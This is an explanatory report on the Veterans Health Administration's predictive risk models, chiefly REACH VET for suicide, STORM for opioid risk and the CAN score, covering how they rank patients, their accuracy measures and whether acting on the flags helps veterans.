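# Lessons from Predictive Algorithms in Veterans' Health Care

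## The veterans' health system and its risk models

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health care arm of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is the largest integrated health system in the United States, meaning that one organisation runs the hospitals and clinics, employs the clinicians and keeps the records. Since 2017 VHA has run a statistical model on those records every month to find the patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Other models rank patients by their risk of overdose, hospital admission or death. Each model gives patients a score that determines their place on a list, and clinicians or managers work from that list. The models do not set anyone's treatment.

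*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says VHA reaches more than 9 million veterans and has 1,298 locations. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, a researcher in VA's suicide prevention office, puts the number of patients in a given year closer to 6 million. The smaller figure matters more for the models because they can score only people with recent records.

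Veterans die by suicide more often than other adults. In 2019, the rate was 31.6 per 100,000 among veterans and 16.8 per 100,000 among non-veteran adults. According to GAO, the veterans' rate was still 52% higher after adjustment for demographic differences. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports an even higher rate among veterans who use VHA, at 39 per 100,000 in 2021. VA made suicide prevention its top clinical priority in its 2018–2024 strategic plan. But about three in five of the veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VHA care that year or the year before, so a model that relies on recent VHA records could not have identified them.

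### Why VHA could start early

Building a risk model requires a large stock of records from before the event being predicted and reliable data on who then had the event, and VHA had both.

*Deploying a national clinical text processing infrastructure* counts 130 separate installations of VistA, VA's long-standing record software. The Corporate Data Warehouse, a central database that holds the clinical and administrative records of all VA patients, makes the system usable for national models. VA is also moving to a new commercial record system. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), VA paused most of that rollout in April 2023 because of patient safety problems, outages and poor usability, and planned to resume it at 13 medical facilities in 2026.

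According to McCarthy, reports from VHA's own sites identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in its care. VA identifies others using death certificate data from the National Death Index, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention maintains. Without the index, the data used to train a model would wrongly count most veterans who died by suicide as not having done so.

### How the suicide work began

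By 2013 VHA had suicide prevention coordinators, a 24-hour crisis line, staff training on risk factors, and a system for flagging the records of patients who had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Clinicians still relied mostly on their own judgement to decide who was at risk, and made limited use of structured tools.

McCarthy explains why screening and known risk factors were not enough to identify patients at risk of suicide. Patients who reported suicidal thoughts on a standard screening question (the ninth item of the Patient Health Questionnaire, a depression form) had a higher risk of suicide, but 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative. Researchers also knew of many individual risk factors, such as bipolar disorder or a recent discharge from psychiatric care, but each alone often had a rather small effect.

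In 2013, scientists at VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began combining suicide risk factors in one model. They built a dataset of patient-months from 2009 to 2011, with every VHA patient who died by suicide and a 1% sample of patients who survived the month. They fitted the model on one part of the data and checked it on the other, then tested how well it predicted suicides over 12 months among all patients alive at the start of fiscal year 2011. This first version used 381 variables.

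A second round of work cut the model's 381 variables to 61, using a form of regression that penalises extra variables and drops those that add little. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who led the refinement, explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that accuracy rises, flattens and eventually falls as variables are added. A model with too many variables starts to fit chance patterns in the old data that do not recur in new patients. VHA piloted the resulting programme in late 2016 and launched it nationally in early 2017 as REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health – Veterans Enhanced Treatment).

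### From a record to a flag

The REACH VET model starts by turning a patient's record into a row of numbers. A variable might be 1 if the record shows a past suicide attempt and 0 if it does not. The model multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The method is logistic regression, and its basic form is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁))

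Here the x's are the patient's variables, the b's are the weights, and p is the predicted chance of the outcome. Fitting the model means finding the weights that give predictions closest to the known outcomes of past VHA patients.

In an example with invented weights, a patient's total is −10.5. The formula then gives a risk of about 2.8 in 100,000 for the month, close to the average monthly suicide rate that Harris and colleagues found among VHA patients. One more item on the record, with a weight of 2, raises the total to −8.5 and the risk to about 20 in 100,000, which is about seven times as high but still very low.

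The probability p is the patient's score, which in REACH VET represents the chance of death by suicide in the next 30 days. VHA ranks all patients by score and flags those above a threshold rank, in this case the top 0.1%. When Harris and colleagues recomputed the scores for five months of 2018, an average of 6,277,109 patients had a score each month and 6,276 were in the top 0.1%.

VHA sets the cutoff score separately at each facility, so a patient flagged at one hospital can have a lower score than an unflagged patient at another. In June 2021, the lists of flagged patients at the seven facilities that GAO examined ranged from 16 to 46 names.

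Setting the threshold by rank keeps the workload constant. If every patient's risk halved overnight, next month's list would be just as long. A probability threshold, such as 1%, would keep the meaning of a flag constant, but the number of flags would vary. VHA's choice makes sense for a programme with limited staff, but it means that a flag doesn't show how high a patient's absolute risk is.

The same records can also carry a "high risk for suicide patient record flag," which is easy to confuse with the REACH VET flag. The patient record flag follows a clinical assessment, whereas the REACH VET flag comes from the model's ranking. GAO compared the two lists from February 2017 to June 2021 and found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans the model identified had no patient record flag beforehand.

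### How to measure whether the flags are right

Take 1,000 invented patients, 20 of whom will have some outcome within a year. A model scores everyone and flags the top 50.

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 938 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, here 8 of 50, or 16%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model had flagged, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The *false negative rate* is one minus sensitivity, or 12 of 20 (60%). People confuse positive predictive value with sensitivity because both have the same 8 patients in the numerator. Positive predictive value divides them by the 50 flagged patients, the group a clinician using the list wants to know about, while sensitivity divides them by the 20 patients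 who had the outcome, the group a health system has to consider if it hopes to prevent deaths.

VHA's researchers have relied on another measure, *risk concentration*, which is the outcome rate in the flagged tier divided by the rate among all patients. In the example, the rates are 16% and 2%, so the risk concentration is eight. A model can have a high risk concentration and still miss most of the outcomes, as this one does.

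Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against positive predictive value. If VHA flagged 100 of these patients and caught 11 of the 20, sensitivity would rise to 55% and positive predictive value would fall to 11%. Positive predictive value also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the quality of the model. With 20 outcomes and 50 flags, even a perfect ranking could not raise it above 40%, and the limit is lower for rarer outcomes.

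Accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is close to useless for rare events. The invented model is 94.6% accurate, but a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and the rates later observed. Eight of the 50 flagged patients had the outcome, so the model is well calibrated for that group if their average predicted risk was 16%. Doubling every prediction would keep the patients in the same order, so the same 50 would be flagged, and positive predictive value and sensitivity would not change. But a clinician who saw the predictions would read 32% where the observed rate was 16%. Calibration therefore matters most where staff see the probability itself, and less where they see only a list of names.

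In *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies and found that many omitted positive predictive value, the share of flags at a given threshold that turn out to be right. The most common measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. This measures how well a model ranks patients, but readers cannot use it alone to work out how many flags will be right.

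### The three main models

| | REACH VET | STORM | CAN score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome predicted | Death by suicide within 30 days | Overdose or suicide-related health care event, or death, within a year | Hospital admission, death, or either, within 90 days or a year |
| People scored | Patients with VHA care in the past two years, about 6.3 million | Patients with an active opioid prescription or treatment for opioid use disorder in the past year | Veterans in VHA primary care, over 5 million |
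| Updated | Monthly | Nightly | Weekly |
| Threshold | Top 0.1% at each facility | Top 5% for mandatory review; top 1% at first | No single threshold; often the top 10% |
| What staff must do after a flag | Review the patient's care, contact the patient, document both | Carry out and document a team case review | No mandatory review in published descriptions |

Under REACH VET, a coordinator at each facility opens the list, finds a suitable mental health or primary care provider for each new name, notifies that provider and writes a note in the record, all within a week. In the following week, the provider reviews the patient's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, then contacts the veteran, explains the raised statistical risk and discusses what further care might help. If the veteran appears on the list again in later months, as often happens, the provider decides whether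 to make contact again. A good model does not guarantee that the programme achieves much, and the programme could be useful even if the model were weak.

STORM, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, covers a narrower group. Its developers evaluated the original model on 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone with a VHA opioid prescription in 2010, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023). STORM's dashboard shows clinicians each patient's estimated risk as a percentage and as one of four levels from low to very high, alongside the patient's risk factors, upcoming appointments and the protective measures already in place. Clinicians can also look up the risk factors of patients they are considering starting on opioids.

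In March 2018, after STORM was introduced, VA ordered its medical centres to review the cases of patients in the top 1% of STORM scores. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) set out a plan to widen this to the top 5%, with half the centres, chosen at random, starting before the other half. By January 2022, *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, listed review of the top 5% by a multidisciplinary team as mandatory. In a case review, staff use the dashboard, the chart and other data to judge the patient's risk and decide whether to add protection, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. They record the result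 in a standard note.

The CAN (Care Assessment Needs) score is the broadest of the three and has the least specific use. It consists of six models. *Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes* lists their outcomes as hospital admission, death, and either one, each predicted over 90 days and over a year. The inputs include diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and past use of care.

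A CAN score is a percentile from 0 to 99 that ranks a patient among other patients, not a percentage chance. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* reports that a score of 80 corresponds to a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death in the next year. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), the median veteran scored at the end of 2016 had a 1.7% predicted risk of admission or death within 90 days.

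Data from Kolla and colleagues also allow a rough check of calibration. The average predicted risk for the same group was 3.7%, and 3.8% of them were admitted or died. One would expect a close match, because the model's developers had trained it on data from 2016.

There is no single cutoff for "high risk" on the CAN scale. Several VA operations use the 90th percentile, and *Two-year change in latent classes of comorbidity among high-risk Veterans* describes the top tenth as a common eligibility criterion for programmes for patients with complex needs. *A machine learning approach to identify distinct subgroups of veterans at risk* instead used a score of 75 or more, to include patients whose risks might be easier to change. Depending on the programme, patients with high scores may receive extra case management or be included in the count that VA offices use to track palliative care.

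### The models among VA's other uses of AI

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. VA's 2024 list had 227 entries (the trade outlet MeriTalk reports 229), four of which dealt wholly or largely with finding veterans at high risk of suicide. The 2025 list, which VA published at the end of January 2026, has 367 entries.

The jump in the total overstates the change in daily practice. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, counts all 367 as operating, but MeriTalk's breakdown by stage lists 138 as deployed, 21 in pilot, 136 in development or acquisition, and 72 retired. The 2024 list had 130 in active use, so the number in use grew by eight. Of the 159 deployed or piloted uses, 107 are in health and medicine. VA classes 215 of the 367 as high-impact AI, the federal category for uses that are a principal basis for decisions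 with significant effects.

The 2025 list includes REACH VET and STORM, along with newer tools of a very different kind. An ambient scribe listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. VA GPT, a general-purpose chat tool open to all VA employees, had more than 95,000 users by early 2026. Staff can prompt it for almost anything, so it doesn't predict a single outcome, and its accuracy can't be measured by counting right and wrong flags as in the table of 1,000 patients.

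## How accurately suicide can be predicted

The patients REACH VET ranks highest die by suicide at many times the average rate, but it does not identify which people will die. Nearly all the patients on a given month's list survive the month, and the list leaves out almost everyone who does die by suicide in that time. David Shulkin, who ran VHA and then VA in the programme's early days, told Government Executive he had heard about veterans who asked their callers, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" Stories like that make it easy to believe that a good ranking of risk can predict what will happen to an individual veteran.

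Two short formulas show how a model can rank well and still miss almost everyone. Write C for the risk concentration, b for the outcome rate among all patients and f for the share of patients flagged. Then:

positive predictive value = C × b

sensitivity = C × f

The average VHA patient has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given month. If flagged patients die at 30 times that rate, as VHA's researchers first found, about 0.09% of them die by suicide within the month. VHA flags one patient in 1,000, so flagged patients account for about 3% of the suicides. Both percentages are low, even at 30 times the average rate, because suicide is rare in any one month and VHA flags few patients.

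### From 381 variables to 61

In *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide* (2015), McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues built the first model, which had 381 variables. Each row of data covered one patient for one month, so a patient could supply more than one row. Some variables recorded how recently an event had happened. Others were interactions, which allow two factors together to change the risk by more or less than their separate weights would. The team kept only 1% of the months that patients survived, which made suicide look about 100 times as common as it is. In logistic regression this distorts only the constant, b₀, which researchers can correct afterwards, and the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

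*Study May Help Department of Veterans Affairs Find Patients with High Risk*, a 2015 press release from the National Institute of Mental Health, reports that the team randomly split the data into two halves, one for fitting and one for testing, each with 3,180 suicides and 1,056,004 controls. In the top 0.1% of predicted risk, the suicide rate was 1,079 per 100,000 patient-years, about 30 times the overall rate of 36.

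Many of the 381 variables overlapped. For example, a patient diagnosed with depression will often also have an antidepressant prescription and several mental health appointments. When two variables hold nearly the same information, ordinary regression can't reliably determine how much weight to give each. It may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight because that fits the old data slightly better, but those weights then predict poorly for new patients.

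Penalised regression discourages this by putting a price on large weights. Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the misfit between predictions and past outcomes, while the penalised version minimises

misfit + λ × (size of the weights)

where λ sets the price. A variable keeps a sizeable weight only if it improves the fit by more than it costs. If "size" means the sum of the absolute weights, the method is the lasso, and many weights fall to exactly zero, so those variables drop out. If it means the sum of the squared weights, the method is ridge regression, which shrinks the weights of overlapping variables but keeps them all. VHA used elastic net, a mixture of the two.

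According to McCarthy, the team first used ten-fold cross-validation to decide how many variables to keep. This means dividing the data into ten parts, fitting the model on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test. The team then used elastic net to choose the variables.

Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing practical suicide risk prediction model targeting high risk patients*, also tried several machine learning methods and found their sensitivities fairly similar. The best method, which adds up many small decision trees, placed 10.7% of suicides in the top 1% of predicted risk and 28.1% in the top 5%. VHA chose penalised logistic regression. The 61-variable model had a sensitivity of 2.2% at the 0.1% threshold, so the high miss rate was already apparent in the 2017 results. The developers did not report positive predictive value.

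### Five months of 2018

Harris and colleagues supplied the missing figure. They took VHA's own scripts for computing past scores, applied the existing weights to every patient alive at the start of March, May, July, September and November 2018, and put the top 0.1% in the high-risk group. They then used cause-of-death records to count suicides over the next 30 days. Their monthly averages fill in the same kind of table as the invented one for 1,000 patients:

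| | Died by suicide within 30 days | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 3.4 | 6,273 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 175.6 | 6,270,657 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 179 | 6,276,930 | 6,277,109 |

The positive predictive value is 3.4 ÷ 6,276, or 0.054%, which is about one death per 1,850 flagged patients. The false negative rate is 175.6 ÷ 179, or 98.1%. The death rate was 54 per 100,000 among the 6,276 flagged patients (3.4 deaths) and 2.8 per 100,000 among the remaining 6.27 million (175.6 deaths), so the flagged group's rate was about 19 times as high.

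Even a perfect model's positive predictive value would have been only 179 ÷ 6,276, or just over 2.8%. The rarity of suicide explains this ceiling but not the drop from 2.8% to 0.054%, which reflects how the model ranked people: the 6,276 it selected included only 3.4 of the 179.

The average of 3.4 deaths is spread across the 141 administrative facilities for which VHA runs the model. At that rate, an average facility would see a patient die by suicide within 30 days of appearing on its list about once every three and a half years, so coordinators cannot learn from experience whether the flags are any good.

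The estimates are also imprecise because the flagged group had only 17 deaths, an average of 3.4 a month over five months. The 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is 12 to 31, which is too wide to show that the model had become worse since 2015. The interval for the false negative rate is much narrower, from 97.0% to 98.8%.

Harris and colleagues list several caveats. The scores VHA computed in 2018 were no longer available, so they had to reconstruct them, and the results may differ somewhat from the originals. They also appear to have ranked all patients nationally, whereas VHA takes the top 0.1% at each facility, so the two lists would not include exactly the same patients. They studied the 2017 model, which VHA has since replaced.

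A more serious worry is that the programme was already running when the model's accuracy was measured. If clinicians prevented some suicides among flagged patients, the model would look less accurate than it was, because a prevented suicide counts as a false alarm. Harris and colleagues think the effect was minimal, because the programme's evaluation found no reduction in suicide deaths. Even a very large effect would not change the conclusion. If the programme had prevented half of the suicides that would have occurred in the flagged group, then without it 6.8 flagged patients would have died by suicide each month, giving a positive predictive value of 0.11% and a false negative rate of 96%.

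### Other outcomes and longer periods

The same list appears much more accurate if the outcome includes suicide attempts as well as deaths. Harris and colleagues counted an average of 2,236 attempts or deaths a month, about 325 of them in the flagged group. The positive predictive value rises to 5.2% and the false negative rate falls to 85.5%. The flagged group's rate of attempts or deaths was 170 times everyone else's.

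The model was trained on deaths but does much better at predicting attempts, perhaps partly because of how each is recorded. Deaths come from death certificates, which cover everyone, while attempts count only if they appear in VHA's records. Patients who are often in VHA care are more likely both to rank high and to have an attempt recorded, so the figure of 170 probably overstates how well the model finds people who will attempt suicide. Still, one in 19 flagged patients had a recorded attempt or died within a month, which is a clinically serious level of risk.

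Harris and colleagues ran the same analysis for veterans involved with the criminal courts, jails or prisons. The false negative rate for deaths was 82.4% in this group, compared with 98.1% among VHA patients generally, but the model also flagged 1.5% of patients instead of 0.1%. Flagging more patients would have captured a larger share of the deaths even if the ranking had been no better. The flagged patients died at 14 times the rate of the rest of the group, a lower ratio than among VHA patients generally. All of these figures are rough because there was less than one death a month among the flagged patients.

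Lengthening the prediction period raises the positive predictive value because more people die by suicide in six months than in one. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) followed 30,288 patients who entered the top 0.1% of predicted risk between March 2017 and June 2018. Within six months, 0.28% had died by suicide, or about one in 360. When the researchers applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the figure was 0.25%. This is further evidence that the numbers are not low because the programme prevented suicides.

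They also followed patients in the next band down, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, excluding anyone who entered the top band within six months before or after. Of these patients, 0.16% died by suicide in six months. Their risk was more than half that of patients above the threshold, and their band is twice as large. VHA stops making lists at the threshold, but there is no evidence in the data that risk drops sharply there.

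Flagged patients were also in considerable danger from causes other than suicide. About 2.2% died of any cause within six months, eight times the number who died by suicide, and 0.5% died of other external causes.

### Is a model like this useless?

Matthew Spittal of the University of Melbourne and colleagues analyzed 53 studies and concluded that machine learning is too inaccurate to be useful either for screening people for suicide risk or for deciding who should get help first, according to the science news site Scimex (2025). *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* notes that most patients flagged as high-risk do not go on to die by suicide, and that following up with all of them can become an unsustainable burden for clinicians.

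The usual reply to concerns about the low positive predictive value is that REACH VET only ranks people for a review that takes little effort. If VHA drew 6,276 names at random each month, the list would include, on average, one person who was about to die by suicide roughly every five or six months. The model's list includes three or four such people every month. With a fixed number of reviews, the model's list is a better choice than a random one, however low its positive predictive value.

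This reply is right up to a point, but its strength depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A positive predictive value of 0.054% is far too low to justify admitting someone to hospital, since about 1,850 people would be admitted for each one who would have died that month. It may be high enough to justify reading a chart and making a phone call. If, for illustration, the review prevented one in ten of the deaths within 30 days among patients on the list, it would save about four lives a year. The monthly lists would produce some 75,000 flags in that year, many of them for the same patients. If the true effect on deaths is zero, the list can be justified only by its effects on attempts, missed care and the other things a review might improve.

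The reply does not support using the list to rule out suicide risk. The list misses 98% of suicide deaths, so a patient's absence from it should give a clinician little reassurance, and Spittal and colleagues are clearly right on this point.

Random selection is also too easy a rival. VHA could choose patients for review in several other ways, some of which need no model.

### Clinicians and questionnaires

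Since 2019, VHA clinicians have used a standard interview, the Comprehensive Suicide Risk Evaluation, which ends with their rating of the patient's acute and chronic risk. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, linked 269,374 of these evaluations, covering 153,736 patients, to later deaths. Patients rated at high chronic risk died by suicide over the next year at 1.74 times the rate of those rated low (the hazard ratio). The hazard ratio for intermediate acute risk was 1.39. High acute risk was not among the ratings they linked to more deaths, possibly because clinicians act on that rating at once.

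Some single answers predicted suicide better than the ratings did. Patients who reported suicidal thoughts had 3.14 times the suicide rate of other patients over the next 30 days, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.51 to 6.54. Anger was associated with a lower suicide rate.

Comparing 1.74 with REACH VET's 19 would be unfair to clinicians. They give this interview mostly to patients someone is already worried about, so even the "low" group is not an average group of veterans. Saulnier and colleagues also adjusted for the other factors in their analysis, which leaves less for the rating to explain. A fair comparison would have clinicians and the model rank the same patients. Barnes, Monteith and colleagues came closer to that in *Developing predictive models to enhance clinicians prediction of suicide attempts among veterans*, which studied 166 veterans in psychiatric hospital.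 Clinicians' predictions of who would attempt suicide in the next six months had an area under the curve of about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with the patient's age, the patient's own prediction and a computer test of implicit associations with death improved on that. The sample was small, but clinicians clearly did better than chance.

Clinicians and the model also identify different patients. In the 2015 work, clinicians had flagged fewer than a third of the patients in the model's highest-risk groups, which suggests that the model adds many patients who would otherwise be missed. This benefit is less clear among patients who died by suicide, because clinicians had often recognized the risk in those the model scored highest. *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk* (Levis, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024) examined the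 last REACH VET scores of 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Those with the highest scores were nine times as likely to have a clinician's high-risk flag as those with moderate scores.

A questionnaire about suicidal thoughts that works in one setting cannot be assumed to work in another. In *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (2025), 95% of attempts were by soldiers who had denied suicidal thoughts or behaviour at their periodic health assessment. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a study of civilian patients, people who reported no suicidal thoughts accounted for only a third of attempts and deaths. Soldiers may have more to lose by answering honestly. In the Army study, a lasso model based on administrative records did far better than asking soldiers directly, with 69.5% of the next six months' attempts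 in the top quarter of predicted risk.

A two-question depression screen, the Patient Health Questionnaire-2, has predicted veterans' suicidal thoughts surprisingly well compared with machine learning. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) used two waves of a national survey, a year apart, to predict which veterans would report suicidal thoughts in the past year. The screen's total score alone had an area under the curve of 0.80. Five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, reached 0.78 to 0.83 with nine variables that a clinic would normally have, and 0.85 to 0.88 with 32 variables.

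This is good evidence that complexity improves prediction little, and it fits the 2017 finding that elaborate algorithms hardly differed from one another. It is weak evidence that VHA could replace REACH VET with two questions, because the outcome was suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicide, and the same people supplied both the screen answers and the outcome. Someone who conceals distress will conceal it both times and be counted as a correct prediction. In VHA's earlier data, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts, so concealment, or thoughts that arose after the screen, could account for most of the deaths.

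### Patients just out of hospital

Ronald Kessler, who led the 2017 refinement, now argues that VHA should focus only on patients who have been in hospital and apply a model to them. He told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, note that about 1% of VHA patients are hospitalized for a psychiatric disorder each year, and that these patients account for nearly 12% of VHA suicides over the following 12 months. The best algorithm in the 2017 comparison did about the same, with 10.7% of suicides occurring among the 1% of patients it ranked at highest risk. The two figures cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable, but a rule that needs only a discharge date seems to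 identify a high-risk group about as well as a model with dozens of variables.

Kessler and colleagues then built a model to rank discharged patients by suicide risk. They used data on 391,018 admissions from 2010 to 2013, with more than 89,000 candidate variables, including neighbourhood data such as local unemployment. They combined many algorithms into one weighted prediction, trained it on the earlier discharges and tested it on the later ones. The 5% of admissions with the highest predicted risk accounted for between 22% and 32% of the suicides, depending on the period. Of the admissions in this group, 1.2% were followed by suicide within 12 months (the positive predictive value).

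The researchers trained separate versions of the model to predict suicide within a week, a month, three months, six months and a year. The one-year version was the most accurate at every period. Even for deaths in the first week, its area under the curve was 0.79, against 0.67 for the one-week version, probably because a single week has too few deaths to learn from. This result supports a suggestion by Harris and colleagues that VHA might do better by training on attempts and deaths together.

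It is hard to tell from the published numbers whether Kessler's factor of three is right. The REACH VET list had a six-month suicide rate of 0.28%. Doubling that gives roughly 0.56% a year, so the hospital study's 1.2% is about twice as high. But the hospital study counted admissions, so a patient admitted three times in the year before death counted as three "cases", and 771 deaths produced 1,195 of them. Counting each patient once could narrow the gap. Kessler was also describing ongoing research, which may use a better model.

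A flag also adds less information about these patients than it would about someone nobody was watching, because hospital staff already know the patients and VHA already requires a safety plan before discharge. Kessler and colleagues had in mind intensive case management, with frequent contact for months, which costs much more than a chart review. However, the timing of the danger is unusually clear, which helps clinicians decide when to call. The suicide rate in the first week after discharge was above 1,100 per 100,000 patient-years, roughly four times the average for the whole year.

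### The veterans ranked low

Targeting hospital patients would miss the other 88% of suicides, and REACH VET misses more. Levis and colleagues define "high risk" as the top 1% of scores, which covers ten times as many patients as the programme flags. Yet only 452 of the 4,810 patients who died by suicide, or 9.4%, were in that tier in the month before death. Another 2,149 were in the rest of the top quarter. The largest group, 2,209 people, scored in the lower three-quarters of all patients.

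Put beside the other results, these figures show how quickly the concentration thins out as the list grows:

| Group | Share of patients | Share of suicides | Risk concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REACH VET list in 2018 (Harris and colleagues) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 19 |
| Top 1% of REACH VET scores (Levis and colleagues) | 1% | 9.4% | 9 |
| Psychiatric inpatients, over the next year (Kessler and colleagues, 2020) | about 1% | nearly 12% | 12 |
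| Top 5%, best algorithm (Kessler and colleagues, 2017) | 5% | 28% | 6 |
| Top 24% of REACH VET scores (Levis and colleagues) | 24% | 54% | 2 |

To cover just over half of the suicides, VHA would have to flag about 1.5 million patients, whose risk would be only about twice the average. Staff could not review that many charts a month, so any help for this group would have to be something VHA could offer almost everyone.

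The patients the model ranked low were more often older and married, with more physical illness and fewer mental health diagnoses. They used fewer mental health services, and more of their data was missing. They also differed by race, which raises questions of fairness. REACH VET scores what is in the record, and the record of a veteran who comes in twice a year about his heart contains very little for it to score. Levis and colleagues suggest using the text of clinicians' notes, which may contain information that the coded fields lack. But if a patient has told no one about suicidal thoughts, the notes won't mention them either.

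## Whether acting on the predictions helps patients

A risk programme is effective if patients do better because VHA flagged them. Measuring that means comparing two rates, only one of which anyone can observe:

effect = outcome rate among flagged patients − rate the same patients would have had without a flag

Researchers can measure accuracy using only the list and later death records, but whether the list helps patients also depends on what clinicians do with it.

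VHA's evaluators found modest changes in care and fewer recorded suicide attempts among patients flagged by REACH VET, but no fall in deaths. A randomised trial of STORM found fewer deaths, though only after statistical adjustment. A later analysis of the same trial found more deaths among patients with opioid use disorder.

*Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which alerts that interrupted the clinician led to a decision about screening in 42% of encounters, compared with 4% for alerts that did not interrupt. This is a large difference in what clinicians did, but it does not establish that patients' health improved.

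National trends can't show whether acting on the predictions helps patients either. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that suicide rates fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among those who were not. But veterans who enrol differ from those who don't, and VHA runs many prevention efforts at once. About 98% of suicides among VHA patients each month are also among people not on the REACH VET list, so preventing every death among flagged patients would barely change the rate. Congress nonetheless passed a funding law in late 2025 that encourages VA to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention, and REACH VET has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

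### The argument for flagging patients

The case for a programme like REACH VET has four premises: that VHA can find people at high risk, that extra care can lower their risk, that they would not have received that care anyway, and that the staff could not do more good with the same hours elsewhere.

The high concentration of risk among the patients the REACH VET model flags supports the first premise. It is harder to say whether extra care lowers that risk, partly because a flag may lead to a phone call, a safety plan, a rebooked appointment or no change at all. McCarthy and colleagues could not test which parts of the programme made a difference.

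The veterans the model identifies are usually already known to VHA, since heavy use of care is one of the things that raises their scores. GAO found that three-quarters of them had no earlier patient record flag, but clinicians may have overlooked fewer of them than that suggests. In 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, 12.8% of top-tier patients who had gone two years without a safety plan received one within six months. With the programme running, 16.8% did, so clinicians would probably have written about three in four of those plans without REACH VET.

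The last premise gets the least attention. Strombotne, Legler and colleagues report in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* that the extra work strained clinicians at many medical centres when VHA extended STORM's mandatory reviews from the top 1% of patients to the top 5%. Time spent reviewing flagged patients' charts is not available for other care, such as calling patients who left hospital the day before. The REACH VET evaluations compare the programme with no programme, so they don't show whether another use of the same hours would have been better.

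### Highest risk and most to gain

Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of a suicide attempt in the next year, which extra care would cut to 19%. Another has a 6% chance, which the same care would cut to 3%. A risk model would rank the first patient higher, but giving the care to the second would prevent three times as many attempts on average.

If p is a patient's risk without extra care and r is the fraction of that risk the care removes, the benefit is r × p. Ranking by p alone gives the right order when r is about the same for everyone, but it can give the wrong order when r varies, and there are reasons to think it does. The highest-risk patients may already receive nearly everything VHA can offer, or have problems that a call and a chart review can't fix. Or they may respond better than others because they have more problems that can be fixed. A model trained only on who died provides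 no information about r.

McCarthy lists two possible target groups in his slides: the patients at highest risk, and patients at more moderate risk who account for a substantial share of all suicides. REACH VET serves the highest-risk group. VHA made a similar choice in the STORM trial, where the researchers left out patients in the top 1% because they expected these patients to benefit from review. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the patients' high risk. Because these patients were left out, the trial provides no evidence about the group VHA worries about most.

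Estimating a treatment's benefit directly requires comparing how similar patients fared with and without it. *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention* describes an algorithm that uses health records to do this for psychiatric hospitalization, and reports that some veterans at risk of suicide benefited from admission and others did not. But clinicians don't admit patients at random. If they admit those who seem worse off in ways the records don't capture, admission will seem less helpful than it is.

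### Why flagged patients improve anyway

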